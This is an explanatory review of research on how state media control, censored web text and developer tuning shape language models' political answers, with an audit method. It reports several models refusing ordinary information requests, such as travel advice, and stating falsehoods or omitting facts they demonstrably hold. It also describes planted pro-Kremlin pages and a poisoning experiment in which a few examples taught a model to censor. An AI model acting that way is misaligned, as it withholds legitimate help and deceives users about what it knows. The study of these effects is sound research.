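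These gaps can also depend on details of the prompt. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested the effect of telling models that a request came from a supreme court. This made Apertus, an open Swiss model, refuse more in both French and German, but the effect was much weaker in German. The differences were small on the medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), where GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu and 0.44% across nine languages, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall.

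Refusal rates can differ widely between languages even where the web is not censored. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested how models would vote in Swiss referendums. When the prompts included more background, Grok refused 50 to 73% of the questions in French but only 22 to 27% in German. As a share of questions, that gap is far larger than most of the gaps between Simplified and Traditional Chinese.

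## Whether the pattern holds in other countries

Patriotism alone could explain why models' answers are more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, since people everywhere tend to write kindly about their own country. Audits of only these two languages cannot rule this out. If patriotism were the whole explanation, answers in Danish should favour Denmark about as much as answers in Chinese favour China. If state control of the media matters, the gap between languages should be larger where the press is less free. Waight and colleagues tested this by extending their paired audit, which compares answers to the same question in two languages, to 37 countries.

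### Countries that have a language largely to themselves

The researchers included only countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language. Without this rule, writers abroad could hide the effect of one government's controls. Suppose censorship leaves a hundred passages about a government in its country's language, ten of them critical. If people in a neighbouring country publish another hundred in the same language, half of them critical, the critical share of the training text about that government rises from 10% to 30%. China only just qualifies, because the researchers count about 71% of Chinese speakers as living on the mainland, far fewer than Yang's nine in ten.

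The researchers also required that the language appear in Common Crawl and that GPT-4o translate it reliably. To test the translation, they had GPT-4o translate 108 questions into each language and back, then measured how close in meaning the results were to the originals. Russia, Iran, Cuba and all the Arab states are missing from the final list, so the sample omits many governments known for controlling the press.

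The researchers measured media control using the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders, which scores countries from 0 to 100. They averaged the scores for 2022 and 2023. Six countries fell in the worst of five bands, "very serious": India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. The six in the best band, "good", were Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden.

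The researchers put about 134 questions per country, 4,941 in all, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the questions were about institutions, and the rest were about leaders or the country as a whole. A model judge then chose the answer that portrayed the country more positively.

The judge preferred the answer in a country's own language more often where the press was less free. In the six freest countries, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the local one. Waight and colleagues connect this with research suggesting that competition between news outlets encourages negative news. The relationship may therefore come partly from free newspapers publishing a lot of criticism in languages few foreigners read, as well as from governments suppressing it. Patriotism alone doesn't explain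 the pattern well, unless people are much more patriotic where the press is less free.

### Other reference languages and other governments

English-language writing could have produced the same pattern if it is favorable to free countries and critical of authoritarian ones. The researchers repeated the audit on a random 30% of the questions, replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese. They chose Spanish as a fairly neutral language. Chinese is a harder test because Chinese state media's support for other authoritarian governments should narrow the gap. The pattern held for every model in both languages, except for Claude 3 Sonnet in Chinese.

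A model might also be more favourable to every government when it answers in a language such as Turkmen. To test this, the researchers asked 30 questions about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. Answers about the United States generally showed no similar relationship with press freedom. Answers about China did to some extent, since models were more favourable to China in the languages of some less free countries than in English. Harsh English writing about China cannot fully explain this, because it should have widened the gap between English and Danish as much as the gap between English and Turkmen. Media in the less free countries may cover China more favourably.

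The press freedom index covers more than censorship, including journalists' safety and the economics of news, so a low score does not mean that a government scripts the newspapers as China's does. The researchers therefore tried five other measures from V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' political systems. One of these records how often a government blocks political information online. The results were similar, though weaker for the measure of governments' technical capacity to censor. The researchers had expected this, because countries such as Haiti have limited press freedom but little technology for blocking websites.

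Questions about leaders showed much smaller differences between countries, especially for the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's reluctance to discuss politicians. The study's choice of leaders may also have contributed, because in most countries half of them were opposition figures. A model influenced by state media might well praise a president and disparage the president's critics, and those two effects would partly cancel out.

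The judge is harder to check in 37 languages than in one, and the human labels that the researchers used to correct their model judges came from the earlier audit in Chinese and English. For the Claude models, the relationship was somewhat weaker when the judge read both answers in the local language rather than in English, but the differences between the press freedom bands remained.

### GPT-5.5 and other newer models

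The team has since repeated the audit on nine newer models. In Good Authority, they present the results for GPT-5.5 and call the pattern unmistakable. They give Turkmenistan and Vietnam as examples of countries whose controls may have caused it. *Cross-National Audit* explains that the 38 countries in their chart include China, which they added as a reference point using the results of the separate audit in Chinese.

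For current models, the reported correlation between press freedom and favourability in the local language is −0.89. A correlation of −1 would mean that the countries lay exactly on a falling straight line. The square of −0.89 is 0.79, so a straight line based on press freedom accounts for about 79% of the variation in favourability between countries. The correlation does not measure the size of the slant. It would be −1 even if the share of more favourable answers rose only from 51% to 55%, as long as it rose in a straight line as press freedom fell.

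Like the newer audit in Chinese, this one leaves out refusals. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of the questions, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's results cover a much narrower set of questions. The program that finds refusals looks for Chinese and English phrases, so it could miss a refusal in Vietnamese unless it searched a translation. Missed refusals would probably make local-language answers look less favourable than they are.

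### Too little text as a rival explanation

Denmark and Tajikistan differ in more than press freedom. Countries with less press freedom are often poorer, and their languages may have less text online. A model may therefore answer questions and translate less accurately in those languages, and may have had less safety training in them.

The amount of text affects how well models represent a country. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, corruption and democracy. The models had to answer as a citizen of a given country, in a language spoken there, for 21 pairs of country and language. The researchers counted an answer as an error if it differed from people's average answer by at least half of that average,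 so if the average was 4, an answer of 6 was an error.

The logarithm of a language's share of the world's websites accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rates across languages and 72% of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's. The languages with the least text had more than five times the error rate of those with the most. Political culture was one of three subjects on which models did noticeably worse in languages with little text.

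These percentages cannot be compared with the 79% for press freedom, because Kazemi and colleagues measured accuracy and the other audit measured favourability. A model that misjudges what Tajiks think about democracy does not necessarily favour their government. A shortage of text could still lead to favourable answers if official websites make up much of what exists in a small language. But a model trained on little Tajik text may instead rely on what it learned from English, and its answers in the two languages would then be much the same.

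Nine of the 37 countries have languages for which Kazemi and colleagues list a share of websites, so a rough comparison is possible.

| Country and language | Share of websites | Press freedom band |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Japanese | 4.5% | problematic |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 3.7% | problematic |
| Turkey, Turkish | 1.8% | very serious |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 1.2% | difficult |
| Vietnam, Vietnamese | 1.1% | very serious |
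| Greece, Greek | 0.5% | problematic |
| Serbia, Serbian | 0.2% | problematic |
| India, Hindi | 0.04% | very serious |
| Tajikistan, Tajik | 0.001% | very serious |

The two languages with the least text belong to countries in the worst band, as we would expect if scarce text caused the slant. But so do Turkish and Vietnamese, which have more text than Greek and Serbian. If scarcity alone caused the slant, models should favour the government more in Greek than in Vietnamese, yet Waight's team chose Vietnam as an example of the slant. The table includes none of the freest countries, so it can't show which explanation is right. A proper test would analyse press freedom, the amount of text and national income together. When one of *Nature*'s reviewers suggested that the amount of text might matter, the team added the V-Dem measures, which rate a country's media and its government's controls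 but not the amount of text.

Clumsy translation or weak safety training should affect a model's answers in a language whichever country the questions are about. The questions about the United States are evidence against both explanations, but not strong evidence, because there were only 16 per language, or 96 across the worst band. The results for Estonian and Lithuanian are stronger evidence. Both languages have few speakers, and developers are unlikely to have done much safety training in them, but models did not favour those countries' governments in the local language.

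Scarce training text and state control may also reinforce each other. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that has little other training text and few speakers elsewhere. For example, a Tajik ministry's press releases would make up a larger share of the text in Tajik than those of an equally productive Japanese ministry would in Japanese.

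Kazemi and colleagues also mention censorship. Tajikistan, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were among the countries where GPT-4o's answers differed most from the survey, and three of the four score poorly on internet freedom. A model trained on a restricted web might misrepresent what people say in private interviews, however much text it had. Mandarin had an unusually high error rate, although its share of websites is about the same as Indonesian's, and the researchers left it out of their main results. The high error rate does not show that censorship misled the model, because the survey in China omitted 18 of the questions and people there may be cautious with interviewers.

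### Vaccine schedules

Waight and colleagues examined childhood vaccination to see whether institutions can influence models without censorship. Health ministries publish official schedules in standard wording, and many other websites copy them. The researchers collected 1,128 recommended ages for vaccine doses from 59 countries, then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for each dose.

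The models usually gave the age recommended in the United States for a dose, whatever the language. Claude 3 Opus did so in 64.8% of cases, GPT-4o in 68.8% and GPT-4 in 77.8%. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 487 doses for which a country's recommendation differed from the American one. GPT-4o's estimated chance of giving the local age was about 8% in countries where 60% of their language's speakers live, and 16.8% in countries where 98% live.

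This supports using the 70% rule, because a government's own text had more influence where few people in other countries used its language. But even in the most favourable case, GPT-4o gave the official local answer only about one time in six. No one had censored the schedules, so the wrong answers also show that a model can fail to give a fact simply because American text is more common.

The questions did not name a country, so another explanation is possible. Someone who asks in Icelandic is probably in Iceland, while someone who asks in Spanish could be in any of about twenty countries. A model that had learned all the schedules equally well might still give the local one more often in Icelandic, because the language is a better clue to where the user lives. The same could apply to political answers.

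### Russian, Ukrainian and English

Russian is not among the 37 languages, but researchers have audited chatbots in it for several years, often alongside Ukrainian. The Kremlin does not control Ukrainian media, so if a chatbot behaves the same way in both languages, the Kremlin's control of Russian media is unlikely to be the reason.

For *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) about Russian politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard often refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian. The chatbots differed considerably in how much they withheld. That would be surprising if the cause were Russian web text, since all three companies could collect it. Urman and Makhortykh focus instead on the companies' safeguards, which can suppress information that the Russian government also wants suppressed,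 even if the companies don't intend this.

Another early audit, *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023), asked two chatbots to judge whether political statements were true. The chatbots failed to answer significantly more often in both Russian and Ukrainian than in English, so a general weakness outside English is a better explanation than Russian censorship. The study calls both languages "low-resource", meaning that they have little training text. That is doubtful for Russian, which has 4.1% of the world's websites according to Kazemi and colleagues, more than Portuguese or Turkish. Safety rules that worked differently outside English could also explain the result.

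*LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) measured how often chatbots mentioned Russia's perspective on the war in Ukraine, which is closer to the content of Russian media. In 2024, Google's chatbot mentioned it in 45% of its answers to Russian prompts and 45% of its answers to Ukrainian ones, so prompting in Russian did not make mentions more frequent. However, an answer that mentions Russia's position may do so to refute it.

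In a more recent audit, the research organisation Policy Genome tested Claude, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex. It asked them about seven well-documented facts, such as who committed the atrocities in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian troops occupied in 2022, and found that the language of a question affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda (Euronews, 2026). The auditor reports in the Kyiv Independent that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% (six of seven) of its answers in Russian and refused the same share of the questions in English.

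Alice's endorsements in Russian could come from Russian web text, Yandex's tuning or both. Its refusals in English are much harder to attribute to training text, since English-language reporting on Bucha is plentiful. An earlier study of political figures, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, found the opposite pattern of refusals. YandexGPT and another Russian model, GigaChat, refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. The researchers suggest that the developers may have adapted both models to a domestic audience. Models from other countries did not clearly refuse more in their main domestic language. Together, the two results suggest that refusals by Russian models depend on the subject and the product as well as the language, which fits rules set by a company better than an effect of web text.

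The Russian audits add little to the evidence that state media make foreign models more favourable to a government, because most of them count refusals, mentions or false claims. A model can become more favourable to the Kremlin without an increase in any of these.

Russia does offer material for a better experiment. Ruwiki is an online encyclopedia that began in 2023 as a copy of Russian-language Wikipedia, and its editors have changed articles to comply with Russian law. Many of its articles can therefore be compared with an original, unlike Baidu Baike's. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the altered articles and another on the originals, then test for missing facts and changes in tone. They would need to use versions from the same date, because Wikipedia's volunteers also keep editing.

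### Pages planted for chatbots to find

State media may have influenced foreign models only incidentally so far, but the Pravda network could be a deliberate attempt to influence them. This large group of websites republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages, and some researchers suspect it is meant to reach chatbots more than human readers. They call this "grooming" a model. The network can publish in languages that Moscow does not censor, so the strategy does not require control of a country's media.

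Such pages could affect an answer in two ways. A developer could include them in a training corpus, and they might then influence the model for as long as people use it. Or a chatbot could find them through a live web search, which requires no training, so an article published in the morning could appear in an answer that afternoon.

A small study in the HKS Misinformation Review found little evidence of grooming. The chatbots rarely cited sites linked to the Kremlin, and they agreed with false claims even less often. Nearly all references to the Pravda network came in response to narrow questions about details that closely matched the network's stories and that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers think the chatbots used these pages because there was little else to find, not because the network had changed the models.

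If this explanation is right, a government that deletes independent reports of an event in its own language leaves a gap that planted pages can fill. Those pages would then influence a model more than their number suggests, whether they reached the model through training or through a search.

ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and counted how often they cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The language made little difference, with such sources appearing in 12 of 60 results in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in German and French. The subject mattered more, as questions about peace talks produced twice as many of these citations as questions about Ukrainian refugees. The Russian sources in the Spanish and Italian results were mostly in English, so a chatbot that searches across languages can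 show one state's English-language propaganda to users in several countries.

These citations are better evidence of live search than of training, because a chatbot usually links to pages it has just retrieved. They do not rule out an effect through training. In experiments, planted text changed models' beliefs when the text made up a thousandth of the training data or less, although removing duplicates would discard many of the network's copied articles. To detect an effect of training, an auditor could switch off web search and ask about a false story that only the network had published before the model's training data ended. If the model repeated details of the story that were not in the question, live search could not be the source.

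## What models built in China show about data and deliberate tuning

Models built in China are trained on more censored web text than foreign models, and their developers also restrict them deliberately. If a behaviour is common in Chinese models but almost absent from foreign ones, the usual amount of Chinese text in a foreign corpus is not enough to produce it. It probably comes from the developers' restrictions or from a much larger share of Chinese text.

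### What Chinese rules require

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must ensure that their training data are lawful and prevent illegal output by screening content and retraining their models. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

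The regulator also checks models after their release. In a 2025 campaign, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for web crawling. It also reported that other companies had improved the programs that block politically sensitive content.

A Chinese model may omit a strike because censors deleted posts about it, because the company kept the remaining pages out of its corpus, or because the company trained the model not to discuss it. Of these, only the censors' deletions can affect a foreign model through the web. A company that screens its data may also drop pages in English, which complicates any test that uses English answers as the uncensored comparison.

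### Refusals by Chinese and foreign models

Pan and Xu asked nine models about 145 people, events, organisations and laws connected with Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put each question to each model in up to 100 separate conversations. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o were 2025 versions.

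The table gives the results for questions in Simplified Chinese. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested.

| Model | Country | Refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 22% |
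| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | about 9% |
| Three GPT models | United States | under 3% | 6–10% |
| Two Llama 2 models | United States | under 3% | not scored |

The difference in refusals is very large, but the difference in accuracy is less consistent. In the study's supplement, BaiChuan and ChatGLM were not significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5. However, a model can't give wrong answers to questions it refuses. If the 8% for BaiChuan is a share of all its responses, it amounts to about a fifth of the questions BaiChuan answered.

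Some of the wrong answers look like deliberate avoidance. One Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship by writing that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and left out the Great Firewall. Other wrong answers could come from missing training text. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Models often invent details about people who rarely appear in their training data, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that sparse data can cause such errors.

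The gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on the thirty less sensitive questions, including those about Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Weaker engineering or different customers should have affected these questions too, so neither explains the larger gap on sensitive questions well. The result is weaker evidence against training text as the cause, because the Chinese web has plenty of material about Xi and the 1911 Revolution and much less about dissidents. Both missing text and deliberate tuning would produce more refusals on the sensitive subjects.

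DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall is easier to interpret. Tourists have written a great deal about Mutianyu, so a shortage of text is an unlikely reason. DeepSeek may have refused because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### What the English answers add

Pan and Xu also asked every model except Ernie Bot the same questions in English. They report that all of them refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if censored text encouraged refusals. But the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If a Chinese model refused mainly because of its Chinese web training text, it should have refused far less often in English, since English books and newspapers cover most of these subjects. Pan and Xu conclude that training text may contribute to the difference between Chinese and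 foreign models but cannot explain all of it.

This comparison has limits, partly because what a model learns from Chinese text can carry over into English, as the slant from scripted news did in Llama 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had refusal rates of 0% in Chinese, so they could not refuse noticeably less in English. The comparison also covers only refusals. Pan and Xu scored accuracy only on the Chinese answers, so their results don't show whether the Chinese models were more accurate in English.

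The foreign models' low refusal rates are better evidence about the web's influence. OpenAI's models presumably learned from many of the same Chinese pages, yet they almost never refused these questions. Censored web text may have made their answers less complete or more favourable to Beijing, but it did not make them refuse simple requests for information about dissidents and protests.

Pan and Xu compared existing models without altering them, so they do not claim that regulation caused the refusals. The models differ in training text, engineering and intended users as well as in the rules that apply to them. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the other Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and one model is not enough to tell whether its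 timing or its origins explain the difference.

A later experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), removes some of these differences by changing only the political details of a request. It found that Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. Their refusals depended more on whether the activity could mobilise people than on whether it supported or opposed the government. King, Pan and Roberts had found the same priority in the posts that Chinese censors deleted. A shortage of text is a poor explanation for these refusals, since a model that can help with an activity in a fictional country has the knowledge to help with the same activity in China.

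The pattern persists in newer models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, although the claims appear in mainstream Western reporting. Compliance dropped by less than ten percentage points for ten of the models, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the requests involved claims critical of China.

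*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared how 19 models described nearly 4,000 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at an international audience differed from those aimed at a domestic one. Companies in the same country can crawl the same web, so this difference suggests that developers' choices matter, though those choices may include what text to train on.

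### From refusing to reframing

A model can also follow the official line without refusing to answer. Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and found R1's answer more favourable to China for 99% of the questions. The figure does not show how much more favourable R1's answers were. It also does not show how much of the difference came from the training text and how much from deliberate tuning, because the models differ in both.

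In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese models, one American and one French, all able to interpret pictures. They mostly asked for descriptions, in Chinese and English, of images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the 1989 protests. Two model judges recorded separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it promoted the Chinese government's account. Describing the tanks near Tiananmen Square as a "military parade" would count as promoting that account.

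| Models and language of the question | Official framing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, in Chinese | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Chinese models, in English | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Foreign models, in Chinese | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Foreign models, in English | 1.6% | 3.6% |

Foreign models asked in Chinese used official framing almost as often as Chinese models asked in English. Language therefore mattered about as much as country of origin, as Guey and colleagues also found. But in Pan and Xu's study of refusals, origin mattered much more. The two results are compatible if developers' restrictions are the main cause of refusals, while a model's tone also depends on what it learned from text in the language of the question.

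The increase in the foreign models is the part of this result most relevant to web text, since neither developer has to satisfy Chinese regulators. But the study included only two foreign models, and Yang and colleagues point out that post-training, as well as pretraining, could produce a difference between languages. The size of the gap between Chinese and foreign models is also uncertain. It was about threefold according to one judge and 1.6-fold according to the other, and it was not statistically significant at the level of whole models after correction for multiple tests.

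Official framing rose from 4.8% of answers to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0% across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, released between August 2024 and November 2025. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and 2.0%, then rose to 4.6%. The models would have seemed to be becoming more open if judged by refusals alone. A search for typical refusal phrases, a common way to detect censorship, found less than 5% of the answers that used official framing.

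Yang and colleagues think a change in post-training fits this trend better than a stable body of training text does. The model generations also differed in size and design, and presumably in pretraining data, so the cause remains uncertain. The typical answer also grew from about 200 to 800 characters, which gave newer models more room to include an official phrase. The judges missed more than half of the cases that a majority of three human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher than the reported percentages, but it is harder to say how much they changed.

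### Facts that censored models still hold

If a model's answers sometimes include a fact and sometimes contradict it, its training text must have contained the fact or enough information to infer it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* found that two Qwen3 models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered the same question correctly. The researchers asked 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and the treatment of the Uyghurs, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models were also good at identifying which of their own answers were false, and the researchers got more facts from them by changing how they asked.

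For these subjects, the developers' tuning explains the false answers better than missing data does. This does not show how many censored facts the models hold overall, because the researchers preferred questions that sometimes produced true answers. The subjects are also famous, and a Chinese model may have learned about them from English text, so the result may not apply to obscure local events.

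Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 questions in English that DeepSeek's R1 censored but three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it skipped the reasoning and gave a standard statement in praise of China or, much less often, a refusal. A lack of information alone would not obviously cause a model to skip its reasoning, so this looks like a trained response.

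The researchers then put the same questions to DeepSeek-V3, which censored only 13% of them. DeepSeek built R1 from the pretrained version of V3, so the pretraining text they share cannot alone explain why R1 censored all the questions and V3 censored so few. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the researchers chose questions that R1 censored, and V3 may censor others that R1 answers.

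In *R1dacted*, the censorship rate also varied with the language of the question. R1 censored 99.6% of the questions in Chinese translation, 81% in Korean and 61% in Persian. The rate for English was 100% by design. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have put less effort into censoring some languages, so the differences may come from tuning.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers and found that the answers sometimes left out facts that appeared in the reasoning. In those cases, the model plainly had the information.

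Some of the censorship may come from outside the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China and found that R1's answers differed significantly from those of a set of mostly Western models, but the answers from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. If both versions had the same parameters, the difference must come from how each service ran the model, such as a filter or a hidden instruction. But Naseh and colleagues report that R1's censorship persists when people run the model privately, so a filter on DeepSeek's own service cannot explain all of it.

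### Foreign products built on Chinese models

Chinese controls can also reach foreign users through the models themselves. A company abroad that builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model also gets any restrictions that the developer trained into the model. These restrictions come from deliberate tuning by a company and do not depend on what foreign crawlers collect. The effect of censored web text on models, by contrast, is a side effect of controls that the state designed for human readers.

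Yang and colleagues warn that products based on Alibaba's Qwen models could inherit the models' official framing, but they did not test any. Pan and Xu mention concerns about one such product, GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists. Foreign developers can also add their own restrictions. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* refers to cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local adaptations of Chinese models censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights. An auditor would have to compare such a product with the original model to find out who introduced the restriction.

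A developer can also train its own model on a Chinese model's answers, and the best evidence on whether this passes on censorship is mixed. DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1, using about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, and the models censored at most 0.3% of them. The researchers counted only refusals and standard pro-China statements, so they may have missed milder slants. Still, imitating a censored model does not necessarily pass on its censorship, and the choice of examples probably determines whether it does.

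To test this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten added, the model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30 added, or about 3% of the examples, the rate rose to 95.5%. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, while mathematics and science scores changed little. Qwen is itself a Chinese model, which may have made the censorship easier to teach, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with a non-Chinese model.

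Auditors of a foreign model could confuse this route with the influence of web text. For example, either could explain the answers about Taiwan that Ko got from NVIDIA's Nemotron model. NVIDIA could investigate by repeating the post-training without the examples that Chinese developers' models generated, which would be far cheaper than repeating the pretraining without Chinese web pages.

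## Auditing and correcting the gaps

Developers have to know what is wrong with a model's answers about China before they can improve them, because each problem needs a different remedy. A model trained to stop refusing questions can still lack the facts to answer them, and adding deleted articles to its training data does not stop refusals that safety training caused. Most audits have measured only tone or only refusals, but one test could combine their methods and also check facts.

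### An audit that separates facts, tone and hedging

The auditor should start with events, because a scorer can check facts about them. One way to find sensitive events is to look at what censors deleted. China Digital Times, an independent news organisation that monitors Chinese censorship, keeps an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, with dates and subject labels. Naseh and colleagues collected 1,965 of these articles and used them and other material from the site to define 96 categories of sensitive subjects.

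Each sensitive event needs a neutral counterpart of the same kind, from about the same time and with a similar amount of English coverage, since models recall widely reported facts better. An audit could pair a factory strike with the opening of another factory in the same province. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* used 646 sensitive topics but only 20 neutral ones, which is too few for this kind of matching. A third group of events, sensitive in other countries but not in China, would show whether a model is cautious about politics in general.

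For each event, the auditor lists about ten short facts, such as the date, the place, who led the protest and how many people the police arrested. Each fact should appear in at least two uncensored sources published before the model's training cutoff. The auditor should write the list before seeing the model's answers, or they might choose facts they know it omits.

The wording of the questions matters too. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, so refusing them had little to do with Chinese censorship. The researchers therefore dropped any prompt that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. An auditor of American models can't do the same, because it would remove some of the refusals the audit is meant to count, so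 people would have to screen the prompts instead.

The auditor then asks an open question about each event, such as what happened at the factory, followed by a direct question about each fact in a new conversation. If an open answer in Chinese omits a fact, comparing the answers helps identify the problem.

| Direct question in Chinese | Direct question in English | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|
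| Right | Right | The model knows the fact but leaves it out |
| Wrong | Right | The model cannot retrieve the fact in Chinese |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model never learned the fact, or cannot retrieve it in either language |
| Refusal | Right | The model withholds the fact in Chinese |

The auditor asks every question in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, English and a language unconnected with the dispute, such as Portuguese. The auditor should turn web search off and ask each question about ten separate times, because answers vary. The open questions should specify a length, since a longer answer has room for more facts. Error messages should be counted separately, because they may come from a filter outside the model. DeepSeek's service, for example, sometimes returned "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

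Three groups of scorers assess facts, tone and hedging separately. The first marks each fact on the checklist as present, absent or contradicted. The second compares the tone of two answers, both translated into the same language, without knowing which language the model wrote them in. The third marks vague wording, but counts it as a hedge only where the checklist contains a fact the model could have stated.

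A model judge can assess most of the answers if people check a random sample from every language and every group of events. If the English and Chinese answers each contain 100 facts, but the judge misses 10% of the facts in English and 20% in Chinese, it will count 90 and 80 and report a false gap. In the earlier study of Chinese models that interpret pictures, the model judges missed more than half of the official framing that human experts found.

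### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests 20 sensitive and 20 neutral events, with ten facts for each. The table shows how many facts a model leaves out of its open answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Facts omitted | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive events (200 facts) | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) | 70 (35%) |
| Neutral events (200 facts) | 70 (35%) | 74 (37%) | 50 (25%) |

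The model omits 25 percentage points more facts about sensitive events in Simplified Chinese than in English. But it also omits 10 points more about neutral events, presumably because its Chinese is weaker. The extra omission on sensitive subjects is the difference between the two gaps:

extra omission = (60 − 35) − (35 − 25) = 15 percentage points

That is 30 of the 200 facts. The same calculation for Traditional Chinese gives (50 − 35) − (37 − 25) = 3 points. If mainland text were responsible, one would expect a much larger figure in Simplified than in Traditional, but that pattern would not rule out safety training that differed between the scripts.

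The auditor can repeat the calculation with the direct questions. Suppose the model fails to give 30% of the facts about sensitive events in Simplified Chinese and 20% in English. For neutral events, the figures are 18% and 14%. The extra omission is then (30 − 20) − (18 − 14) = 6 points, so more than half of the original 15 points would come from facts that the model can give but leaves out unless asked. Adding text to the training data might do little to fix those omissions.

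The margin of error should be based on the number of events, not the number of facts. If three strikes accounted for all 30 extra omissions, the audit would have found a problem with those strikes, not with sensitive subjects in general. The calculation also assumes that, without censorship, the gap between languages would be the same for both groups of events, so its accuracy depends on how well the auditor matched the groups.

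### Tracing an answer to its training text

An audit can locate a gap, but finding its source requires access to the training data. A few developers publish theirs, including the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute that makes the Olmo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. For one of the models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

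The tool is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Suppose an answer contains "the strike ended on Monday", and the closest passages in the training data are "the strike began early" and "the strike ended in June". The tool finds where the answer's wording would go in the sorted list, which is just after "the strike ended in June". The longest match must be next to that place, so the tool checks only the entries on either side and finds "the strike ended". It repeats this search from every token in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

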